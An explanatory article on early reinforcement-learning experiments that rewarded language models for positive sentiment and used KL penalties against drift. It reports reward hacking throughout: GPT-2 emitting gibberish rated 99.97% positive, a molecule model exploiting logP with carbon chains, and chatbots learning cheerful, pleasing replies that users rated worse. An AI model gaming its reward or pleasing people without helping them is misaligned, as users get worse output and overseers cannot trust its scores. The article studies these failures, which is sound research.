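# Early positive-sentiment reward experiments and what they showed about reward hacking and KL penalties

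## Background: rewarding a language model for positive text

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model, with a classifier's estimate that its text was positive in tone as the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that, with no other constraint, the model produced gibberish that the classifier rated 99.97% positive. To prevent this, the researchers penalized the model for drifting away from the original model. This penalty later became standard in chatbot training.

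### From predicting text to choosing it

A language model assigns a probability to any string of text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. For example, if the model gives "great" a 10% chance after "The film was", and then gives a full stop a 30% chance, the continuation "great." has a probability of 3%. To generate text, a program draws the next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Ordinary training adjusts the network to make text that people wrote more probable, whether or not that text is cheerful or true.

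In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase that reward. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes how this applies to text. The language model is the agent, picking the next word is the action, and the reward comes once, at the end of the sequence. The method builds on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The program samples a sentence, scores it, and compares the score with an estimate of the average score. The update then makes the sentence's words more likely in those positions if it scored above that estimate, and less likely if it scored below.

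The scoring function can be anything that returns a number, because the algorithm uses only its output. This allows scores that cannot be differentiated, such as a count of overlapping words. It also means that the update reinforces every word in a high-scoring sentence, including words that did not contribute to the score.

Starting from scratch doesn't work. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words or so, a random policy has practically no chance of hitting on a sentence worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. They began instead with a model that could already predict text. The OpenAI group did likewise: their policy starts as an exact copy of a pretrained language model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model, the fixed point for measuring drift. (Earlier papers call it the prior.)

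### The sentiment score as a proxy

A sentiment classifier is a network that reads a text and estimates the probability that it is positive. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon product reviews. They used the log odds as the reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". Log odds of 0 correspond to a 50% probability of "positive", +2 to about 88%, +4 to about 98%, and +8 to about 99.97%.

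The scale has no upper limit. Going from +4 to +8 earns as much reward as going from 0 to +4, although the first increase changes the probability by less than two percentage points. So the incentive to score higher doesn't weaken once the text is clearly positive.

This number is a proxy reward, a score that researchers optimize because they can't directly measure what they want, which here is a continuation that makes sense and that a reader would find happy. The score comes from a network fitted to product reviews, so it tracks that goal quite well on product reviews but can diverge from it on other text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course of the problem. Early in training, a high proxy score goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward kinds of text that were rare in the evaluator's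 training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

### Measuring drift: KL divergence

Researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a policy has moved from the reference model. They sample many texts from the policy and, for each one, divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the reference model gives it, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

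Suppose there are only two possible outputs, "good" and "bad". The reference model gives each 50%, and after training the policy gives "good" 90% and "bad" 10%. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

If the reference model gives "good" a 50% probability, a policy that always writes "good" has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and one that writes it 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37 nats. If the reference model gives "good" only 1%, the divergence of the 90% policy rises to about 3.8 nats, roughly ten times as much. The divergence is therefore much larger when a policy adopts text the original model almost never produces than when it favors text the model already tends to produce.

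The KL divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. In the 50/50 case, a policy that never produces "bad" has a divergence of only 0.69 nats, but swapping the two models in the formula would make it infinite. The penalty for a policy that stops producing some outputs is therefore fairly small.

The divergences at each token add up over a longer text, so a 24-token passage in which every token shifted as in the first example would have a KL divergence of nearly 9 nats. For comparison, the crudest way to optimize a score is to sample n texts and keep the best one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of this procedure as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 texts and about 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

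### Why sentiment came early

Labels for tone were plentiful. The Amazon collection alone held more than 82 million reviews, and reviews come with star ratings attached.

People can also judge tone quickly, but they often disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues later replaced the classifier with human judges, 5,000 comparisons were enough for the sentiment task, while summarizing took up to 60,000. Two hired labellers who each picked the most positive of four continuations chose the same one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers agreed with one another 62% of the time. The hired labellers agreed somewhat more often on summaries of Reddit posts (46%) than on tone, probably in part because the four continuations all came from the same model and often differed little.

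There was also evidence that language models learned sentiment without labels marking text as positive or negative. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 internal units only to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character) in the Amazon reviews. When they fitted a simple classifier to these units, a single unit provided nearly all of its predictive power. A threshold on that unit's value sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. They left open why this happened, but guessed that sentiment is such a large part of a review that tracking it helps predict the text.

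Picking out a concept that the network already represents takes few labels. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that on a standard set of film-review sentences, 11 labelled examples were enough to match one earlier system trained on 6,920, and 232 were enough to match the best earlier system. Ziegler and colleagues cite this result as a possible reason their own style tasks needed so little human data.

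Radford and colleagues then used the unit to control the sentiment of generated text. Holding it at +1 produced favourable reviews, one of which begins "Best hammock ever!", and holding it at −1 produced unfavourable ones. The control was imperfect, since the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, but much of the text was still readable. They set the unit's value directly, without training the model to produce text that maximised it.

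On Yelp reviews, which cover businesses rather than products, the model's accuracy stopped improving much after about ten labelled examples. OpenAI noted that the model struggled more the less a text resembled review data. This matters when the sentiment score is used as a reward, because rewarding a high score does nothing to keep the generated text similar to reviews.

### Earlier rewards: BLEU and ROUGE

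Much of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text used formulas that count overlap with a human-written answer. BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, measures how many of the machine's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in a human translation, and lowers the score for output that is too short. ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries. ROUGE-2, in the form Ranzato and colleagues used, is the share of adjacent word pairs in the human summary that also appear in the machine's summary.

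Optimizing these scores raises them. Ranzato and colleagues took their summarizer from 13.01 to 16.22 on ROUGE-2 and their translator from 17.74 to 20.73 on BLEU. But the summarizer they trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the model trained without reinforcement learning. They read this as a reason to train on whichever metric the final test uses. One could equally read it as a warning, since training on one rough measure of quality had lowered the score on another rough measure of the same quality.

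In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) found that reinforcement learning improved BLEU scores but barely changed human ratings of the translations. They suggested that the raters may have missed a real improvement, since the comparison used only 500 examples and the BLEU gain was small (0.81 points), or that BLEU may not track what raters value.

With summaries, the result was a drop in quality. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) at Salesforce trained a news summarizer by ordinary word prediction. They then trained one version of it purely on ROUGE-L (a variant based on the longest word sequence shared with the human summary) and another on a mixture of ROUGE-L and word prediction. Human raters scored summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters per summary.

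| Training | ROUGE-1 (single-word overlap) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the best overlap score was by far the least readable. Its most common fault was ending summaries with a string of broken sentences. One summary of a motor-racing story starts sensibly and ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .", yet it scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the word-prediction version. Paulus and colleagues concluded that optimizing a single metric such as ROUGE "can be detrimental to the model quality".

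To fix this, they kept word prediction in the training objective, reasoning that a language model's probabilities capture readability better than overlap does. This resembles the KL penalty in that one term rewards a higher score while another keeps the model close to ordinary language, but the reference here was a set of human-written summaries instead of a frozen copy of the model.

### Reward hacking, overoptimization and distribution collapse

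Researchers use the names for these failures loosely. Wang and colleagues list reward overoptimization and reward gaming among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat overoptimization and reward hacking as the same thing. The distinctions are still worth keeping because the failures have different fixes.

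Reward hacking means scoring highly on a proxy without achieving what the proxy was meant to measure. The stray "And." at the end of the racing summary is a small example. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a policy as hacking the reward if it does worse on the true objective than the base policy it is compared with. The ROUGE-only summarizer meets this definition because both of its human ratings were lower than those of the model it started from. Google's translator does not meet it, since its raters noticed hardly any change.

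In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that across all possible randomized policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless as a guide. The proof shows that bad policies exist, but not that a particular training run will reach one, so methods that limit how far training moves the policy may still help.

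Overoptimization is training against a proxy past the point where the real goal stops improving and starts to get worse. For example, a story generator trained with a sentiment reward might at first drop needlessly gloomy endings, and readers would like its stories better. Later it might put praise in every line, and readers would like the stories less even as the reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues produced this pattern under controlled conditions. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and optimized against smaller models trained on its labels. The score from the large model rose, peaked and then fell. Stopping earlier would have helped in this case, unlike when a proxy is bad from the outset.

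Distribution collapse is a loss of variety, and it can happen even when the reward is right. If one continuation has a true value of 8.0 and another has 7.9, a policy that alternates between them averages 7.95, while a policy that writes only the first averages 8.0. Maximizing average reward therefore eliminates the second continuation, even though it is nearly as good. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue more generally in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one sequence scores highest, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that sequence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the average-reward objective, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that output diversity keeps declining without a KL term.

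Improving the reward model can therefore reduce hacking without reducing collapse. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to preserve a model's full spread of probabilities, even for translation or summarization, where they grant there is a case for needing only a single best output. The spread provides a usable measure of the model's uncertainty, and the most probable output is often a poor one.

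## KL control in music, molecules and chatbots, 2016 to 2019

The KL penalty came from control theory, where it first appealed to researchers because it made hard problems solvable. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2007) considered a system that moves between states at random with fixed probabilities. A controller may change these probabilities, but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. With this penalty, the best policy has an exact formula, which multiplies the original probability of each move by a factor that is larger for better destinations, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Moves that were originally impossible stay impossible. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the same kind of formula for whole sequences of moves and called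 these problems KL control.

The reference doesn't have to stay fixed. In *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) proposed training in rounds, with the policy from each round serving as the reference for the next. They proved that the expected cost never rises from one round to the next. But a moving reference only slows the policy's change and doesn't limit how far it eventually moves from its starting point. A frozen reference keeps pulling the policy back towards that point, and researchers used this version for text generation.

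### Music rules as a reward

In 2016 Natasha Jaques, then an intern with Google's Magenta team, tried this on a neural network that writes melodies. She explains the work in plain language in *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (Magenta, 2016), and *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) gives the full version.

The music experiments started with a small recurrent network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. It predicted notes with 92% accuracy on songs held back for testing, but the melodies it generated were dull, and 63.3% of their notes belonged to a stretch in which one note repeated too many times.

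Jaques and colleagues made three copies of this network. The first learned to estimate how much reward each possible next note would lead to, and the second, which changed more slowly, steadied those estimates. The third never changed. It was the reference model, and its job was to supply the probability that the original network would have given to each note. The reward for a note was then

reward = log p(note | melody so far) + (music score) / c

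where p is the frozen copy's probability and c sets the balance between the two terms.

Each melody's score came from hand-written rules, based partly on a textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint. Melodies earned points for staying in key, starting on the key's home note, following a large leap with a move in the opposite direction, and playing motifs (bars with at least three different notes). They lost points for playing a note more than four times in a row. Jaques didn't think these rules were complete, or even necessary for good music. She was worried about reward hacking from the start, and kept the frozen copy in the reward so that the network would not end up "learning a simple composition that can easily exploit these rewards".

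The formula above is not quite a KL penalty. A full penalty adds log p and also subtracts log π, where π is the policy's own probability for the note. The first part rewards notes that the original network considers likely. The second rewards the policy for spreading its choices. If the second part is missing, the best policy always plays the single highest-scoring note. Jaques and colleagues trained one model without it, which they called Q, and two with the full penalty, Ψ and G. The full objective is

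average (music score) / c − KL(policy ‖ reference model).

Multiplying through by c shows that c is the penalty coefficient β. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI later optimized an objective of the same form.

For the melodies c was 0.5, and Todorov's formula gives a feel for what this means. If a note were the only choice to make, a score of +1 would multiply its original probability by e², or about 7, before rescaling. A score of +3 would multiply it by about 400, and a score of −100 would make it practically impossible. The rules did in fact charge −100 each time a note repeated excessively, while a unique highest or lowest note earned only 3 points, at the end of the melody. Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model and counted how often they followed the rules:

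| Behaviour | Original network | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessive repeat | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The heavily punished fault almost disappeared. Unique highest notes became rarer even though the rules rewarded them, probably because the reward was so small.

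G's melodies were the most probable of the three tuned models' under the original network, yet more than a quarter of its notes were outside the key, a mistake the original network almost never made. Evidently, a tuned model's output can have a high average probability under the reference model and still lack some of that model's strengths.

For comparison, Jaques and colleagues also trained a model on the music rules alone. The frozen copy of the original network gave this model's notes an average log probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 1 in 38. There were 38 possible actions at each step, so the original network predicted this model's melodies no better than blind guessing would. On real songs held back for testing, its average was about −0.25, or better than 3 in 4. Jaques and colleagues describe the rules-only model as essentially a random policy relative to the original network.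 This means its notes were improbable under that network, not that the model picked them at random. All three models with the frozen copy in their reward stayed well above −3.65 through three million training steps.

To find out whether the tuned melodies sounded better, the researchers had crowdworkers compare pairs of melodies, and collected 192 ratings. Listeners clearly preferred all three tuned models to the original network, and preferred Q and Ψ to G. The comparison didn't include the model trained on rules alone, so the ratings support tuning with rules and a frozen copy over no tuning, but don't show how much the frozen copy contributed to the sound. Higher values of c kept the melodies closer to the original network, but the researchers thought that 0.5 sounded better.

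### Molecules and the carbon chain

The second experiment in *Sequence Tutor* produced a clear case of reward hacking. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES. Creatine, for example, is "CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N". A network trained on such strings can generate new molecules the way a language model generates sentences. Only 30.3% of the untuned network's strings described a valid molecule.

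The reward combined several scores from an open-source chemistry library. These measured whether the molecule was valid, how easily a chemist could make it, how closely it resembled known drugs in general (QED), and whether it dissolved more readily in an oily liquid than in water (logP). The reward also penalized unrealistically large carbon rings.

The model exploited the reward in two ways. It produced the string "N", which is ammonia, over and over, or it produced "CCCCC...", a plain chain of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues patched the reward by adding one penalty for strings shorter than any in the training data and another for runs of carbon longer than any there. They don't report how strong the KL penalty was when they saw the exploit, so it could have been too weak, or even absent. Either way, they did not rely on the KL penalty alone to fix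 the problem.

For the final run they used Ψ, with c at 2.85. This had mixed results:

| Measure | Original network | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Difficulty of synthesis (lower is easier) | 2.77 | 1.79 |
| Resemblance to known drugs (QED) | 0.678 | 0.417 |

QED fell by more than a third even though it was part of the reward. The tuned model had moved towards simple, carbon-rich molecules, which are more likely to be valid, easy to make and high in logP, and the gains on those scores outweighed the loss on QED. The KL penalty did little to stop this because carbon was already very common in the original network's output, so using more of it added little to the divergence.

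Other chemistry tools from about the same time also kept the trained model close to a pretrained one. *Molecular De Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) starts an "Agent" network as a copy of a "Prior" network trained on a database of molecules. Training moves the Agent towards a target that combines the Prior's probability for each string with a score for the molecule's desirability. One stated aim was to avoid overly simple structures, a fault that remained in the molecules generated by the tuned model in *Sequence Tutor*.

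### Chatbots and their users' reactions

It's much harder to write down what makes a good conversation than to list the rules of melody. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), a group at MIT tried to infer the reward from how people responded. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and a bot's reply. They then trained new bots on this fixed record, without live conversations, so that they could test a bot before releasing it to the public.

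A bot that learns only from a fixed record also can't test its estimates of reward. The method, Q-learning, estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring and favors the word with the highest estimate. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and so few conversations, many of these estimates are little more than guesses, and the highest one tends to be much too high. A bot that could talk to people would correct the error by trying the word and getting less reward than expected. The KL penalty was therefore also meant to keep the bot away from words for which the data gave no evidence.

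The reward was a weighted sum of seven items, with fairly even weights:

- the sentiment of the user's reply
- a shift from negative to positive sentiment over the conversation
- laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha" in the user's reply
- the number of words the user typed
- the length of the conversation
- similarity of meaning between the user's message and the bot's reply
- questions from the bot, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark

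The two sentiment items made up about 28% of the total weight. To measure sentiment, the group used a network that predicts which of 64 emojis fits a text, and gave each emoji a positive or negative weight by hand.

Ninety crowdworkers then chatted with the bots for at least three turns each and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total score between 5 and 35.

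Without KL control, the bot asked a question every turn and filled its 30-token limit every time. One reply began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". The bot likely asked so many questions because this was the only one of the seven reward items it could earn without help from the user. The padding is harder to explain from the reward alone, since none of the items rewarded longer replies from the bot. It may have come from the inflated estimates.

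With KL control and Ψ-learning, the total rating rose from 11.91 to 14.67, and fluency rose from 2.36 to 3.73. The group also tested a bot in which the original model proposed candidate words and the learned estimates picked among them. This bot scored only 10.58. Its estimates had drifted during training, and the original model had no influence on them. In this study, unlike the music study, people rated bots trained with and without the penalty, so it is better evidence that the penalty itself helped.

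The bots with KL control also became polite and cheerful, although no part of the reward scored their own tone. When a user asked one of them what was up, it replied that it was "so happy that you're not alone". The group noticed the same change in all the models trained on the combined reward, and afterwards compiled lists of polite, supportive and cheerful phrases to measure it. Presumably, the bots learned to be cheerful because cheerful replies had drawn warm responses in the recorded conversations.

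Bots trained on a single reward signal showed similar effects. The one trained to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful of all the bots. The one trained to make users write more became very polite but was not the best at getting long replies. The KL penalty could hardly have prevented this drift, because phrases such as "I'm glad" and "that's really nice" are common in ordinary conversation, and a bot can use them much more often without moving far from the reference model.

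### Did users like the trained bots better?

To see which rewards were most useful, the group trained separate bots, each on a single reward and all with KL control. A year later, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, with 45,179 exchanges, 80 new raters and conversations of at least six turns. The main experiment used a simpler starting model, so results can be compared within each of the two columns below but not between them.

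| Reward for the bot | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Users' manual votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Laughter from the user | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Avoiding repetition | – | 15.48 |
| Positive sentiment in the bot's own replies | – | 12.05 |
| None (untuned model) | 18.59 | 16.03 |

In 2019 the bot trained on user sentiment scored highest, and the bot trained on manual votes scored well below it. Jaques and colleagues concluded that learning from people's reactions scales better than asking them to vote, because users seldom voted. The evidence for this is weaker than that gap suggests, because the two scores had overlapping margins of error of about 1.5 points each, and in 2020 the vote-trained bot scored slightly higher than the sentiment-trained one.

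The bottom row is more troubling because the untuned model's quality score, 18.59, is higher than any trained bot's. The 2019 study reported in a footnote that the trained bots drew more positive reactions than the untuned model but did not get better quality ratings. It left out the untuned model's score, which the 2020 paper printed in an appendix beside the same scores for the trained bots. Users therefore reacted more warmly to bots they rated lower, which fits the earlier definition of reward hacking if the ratings stand for the true goal. KL control made the damage much smaller than it was without the penalty, but on these ratings the best decision would have been not to train at all.

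Jaques and colleagues gave two explanations. One was that the rewards did not cover everything that makes a conversation good. The other was repetition. They suspected that, with so little data, the bots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the record. In 2020 the largest gap between the untuned model and the trained bots was in diversity, where the untuned model scored 4.05 and the better of the two main KL-controlled bots scored 2.65. Subtracting log π in the KL penalty is supposed to counter this narrowing, but here it wasn't enough. The best single reward in 2020 was the one for avoiding repetition, which seems to fit the second explanation.

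### The bot's own tone and the user's reaction

"Rewarding positive sentiment" can mean two different things. A researcher can score the bot's own words, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their classifier, or score what the other person writes back. A bot can earn the first kind of reward by itself, simply by using happy words. The second depends on a person, which makes it harder to collect, although a bot can still learn to please people without helping them. (Later chat products ran into this when developers trained on user approval.)

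The 2020 study tested both, and the bot rewarded for its own sentiment had the lowest total score of the eight single-reward bots. Raters gave it 1.88 for diversity, compared with 4.05 for the untuned model. Yet it drew the most positive reactions of the eight, on a measure that combined signals such as the user's sentiment and laughter. People evidently responded warmly to a constantly cheerful bot during the conversation, but gave it low ratings when asked about the conversation's quality.

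*HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, makes the same comparison. The researchers rewarded one version of their model for the sentiment of its own reply, and another for the sentiment that a second network predicted in the user's next message. Neither version used a KL penalty. To keep the language readable, the researchers mixed in ordinary training on human replies, as Paulus and colleagues had done for summaries.

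The difference shows in how the two versions answered someone who had frozen when it was their turn to board a roller coaster. The model rewarded for its own tone replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!", and the model rewarded for the predicted reaction replied "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." The second reply is less positive but much more appropriate. Crowdworkers rated replies in 50 dialogues from 1 to 5:

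| Training | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies only | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| With reward for the bot's own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| With reward for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |

Here the models trained with either reward beat the model trained without one, the opposite of the MIT result. This may be partly because the MIT raters judged whole conversations, while Shin and colleagues' raters judged single replies and so wouldn't mark a bot down for saying much the same thing every time. The user's reaction in *HappyBot* was also only predicted, by a network that was right about 71% of the time, and no real user answered the bot during training.

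## GPT-2 trained toward positive sentiment in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues applied the KL penalty from the music and chatbot experiments to a much larger language model and chose a simpler task than conversation. The model continued a short book excerpt for about a sentence and received more reward the more positive the text was.

### The task and the training run

The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which OpenAI had trained on web pages. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it further on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, so that it would continue stories in a narrative style. They kept a frozen copy of this book-trained GPT-2 as the reference model.

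The researchers also sharpened the model's probabilities by using a setting called temperature, which they set to 0.7. This changes odds of 2 to 1 between two tokens to about 2.7 to 1, making the text more predictable and usually more coherent. The reference model used the same temperature, so the sharpening didn't count as drift.

Each training episode had five steps:

1. The program drew an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus.
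2. The policy wrote a continuation of 24 tokens.
3. The reward function scored the excerpt and the continuation together, as one text.
4. The program subtracted the KL penalty for that continuation.
5. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated the policy.

PPO adjusts token probabilities much as REINFORCE does, but it removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates. A big change based on a few samples can ruin a policy.

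Training ran for 2 million episodes in batches of 1,024, or nearly 2,000 rounds. The 20% limit resets every round, so the changes can compound. A token whose probability grew by 20% in each round would be about six times as likely after ten rounds. PPO's own limit therefore does little to keep a policy near its starting point, for the same reason that a moving reference doesn't. Padula and Soemers (2024), in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, explain that the usual version of PPO for language models adds a penalty for distance from the initial model, on the assumption that a good policy lies close to that model.

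Ziegler and colleagues sometimes held β fixed, but two runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the sentiment runs with human labels, they instead set a target divergence of 10 nats. The program raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% at a time.

### Two rewards for positive text

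The sentiment experiments used two rewards. One was the log odds from the Amazon review classifier, which Ziegler and colleagues called the mock reward because the classifier stood in for a human judge. They knew exactly what they were optimizing and could compute it for any text, so they could check how close training came to the best possible result.

The other reward came from people. Labellers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. Their instructions were to consider the moods of the characters and narrator as well as the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. The researchers had earlier asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but dropped this approach because two good labellers often used the scale differently and scores drifted as labellers got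 used to the changing samples.

They then trained a reward model on these choices. It was another copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that outputs one number for a text. To turn four of these numbers into a prediction, the program raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by their total. Suppose the reward model scores the continuations 2, 1, 0 and 0. The powers are about 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks the first continuation is 7.4 / 12.1, or 61%. If the labeller did pick it, training adjusts the network to raise that chance.

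Finally, the researchers rescaled the reward model's scores so that the reference model's continuations averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 1. These scores aren't comparable to the classifier's, because +2 from the reward model means two standard deviations above the reference model's average, while +2 from the classifier means an 88% probability of "positive".

More importantly, the classifier was trained only on product reviews, while the reward model was trained on continuations of book excerpts, which is what the policy would be writing. Neither network learned to detect whether a text made sense, since the labellers' instructions were about mood. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of the task's definition as well as a safeguard.

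### Training without the penalty

To show the penalty's effect, the researchers trained a policy on the mock reward without it. The paper prints two of this policy's continuations for each of three excerpts. The first excerpt describes a woman's love for a man, the second is an argument about someone's clothes, and the third has a character wondering whether a man was really aboard an aircraft that exploded. All six continuations are the same: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

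The policy's mean score was about +8.0, or 99.97% positive. The classifier read each excerpt along with its continuation, so this string was presumably enough to make it rate even the passage about the exploding aircraft as positive.

The text from this run was meaningless, which is reward hacking, and it was the same whatever the excerpt, which is distribution collapse. The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many different outputs, and aimed for 30 nats of entropy. Over 24 tokens, that is about as much variety as picking among three or four equally likely tokens at every step.

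With the entropy bonus, the continuations did vary. Some include the name Liam, one includes Chloe, and several contain "prisingly", a fragment of "surprisingly". But all six printed samples are gibberish and contain the words "Love this ride instantly". The mean score was again about +8.0. An entropy bonus rewards variety whether or not the text is likely under the reference model.

The vocabulary probably came from positive product reviews, where satisfied customers might write "love this", "easily" and "instantly".

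The repeated string has about 11 tokens. If the reference model gave each of them a probability of 1 in 1,000 and this policy always wrote the string, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model would be roughly 11 × ln 1,000, or 76 nats. The later runs with human labels had a target of 10 nats.

### Why the classifier rated gibberish so highly

The classifier had learned only to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Happy and unhappy customers both write more or less grammatical English, so checking grammar would not have helped separate them, and the classifier did not learn to do it. Words such as "love" and "easily" were much more useful. In a real review, these words appear in full sentences and are good evidence that the customer is pleased. In a string that contains almost nothing else, they can add up to a very high score even though the string expresses no one's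 opinion.

The classifier also had only two labels, "positive" and "negative", and no option for "neither". Its 99.97% is best read as an estimate of how likely the text is to be positive if it is a review. That estimate may be reasonable, but the text is not a review, and the score doesn't indicate that.

Other researchers had already described this weakness. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a program that removes words from a text one at a time. In one example, after a question about a sports team lost the word "Broncos", a person could no longer tell which team it was about, but the network stayed confident in its answer. The researchers call such inputs "rubbish examples" and argue that the network can't lower its confidence on them because nobody trained it to.

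*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives an additional, mathematical reason that applies to ReLU networks, a common family. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the log odds usually keep rising or falling at a constant rate, so the network's confidence approaches 100%.

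This argument doesn't strictly apply to OpenAI's classifier, a transformer that read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, because a string of 24 tokens can't be infinitely far from the training data. But it is a reason not to assume that a network becomes less confident as its inputs become stranger. Hein and colleagues had to add this behaviour deliberately, by training image classifiers to give low confidence far from their data. This worked well, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

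Even with a classifier like this, most nonsense probably wouldn't score +8, but reinforcement learning is good at finding the nonsense that does. A run of the usual length scores 2 million continuations, and each update moves the policy toward whatever has scored best so far.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that rank near the top of public benchmarks. Random strings of tokens got low scores, but gibberish found through reinforcement learning with no KL penalty scored far above good answers from GPT-5. So these reward models give most nonsense low scores, but an optimizer can still find exceptions.

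The reward curve doesn't show whether the writing is getting worse. Padula and Soemers trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and found that the score rose faster and finished higher without the KL penalty. They didn't measure the quality of the writing, and they acknowledged that it might have got worse.

### How many comparisons training needs

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to optimize for human judgments, which are expensive, so they first used the classifier to estimate how many they would need. They simulated a labeller who always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score. They then fitted a reward model to the simulated choices and trained a policy on it with the KL penalty.

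With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy's classifier score rose nearly as high as when the policy trained on the classifier directly. These runs used a smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and a KL target of 8 nats. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the reward model than with the classifier.

Because the researchers could compute the mock reward for any text, they could estimate the highest score that any policy could reach at a given KL divergence. After 2 million episodes, their policies were still well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. Policies allowed to drift further from the original model scored higher but wrote less natural text. The score kept rising with drift throughout the range they tested, so they could not have used it to decide how much drift to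 allow.

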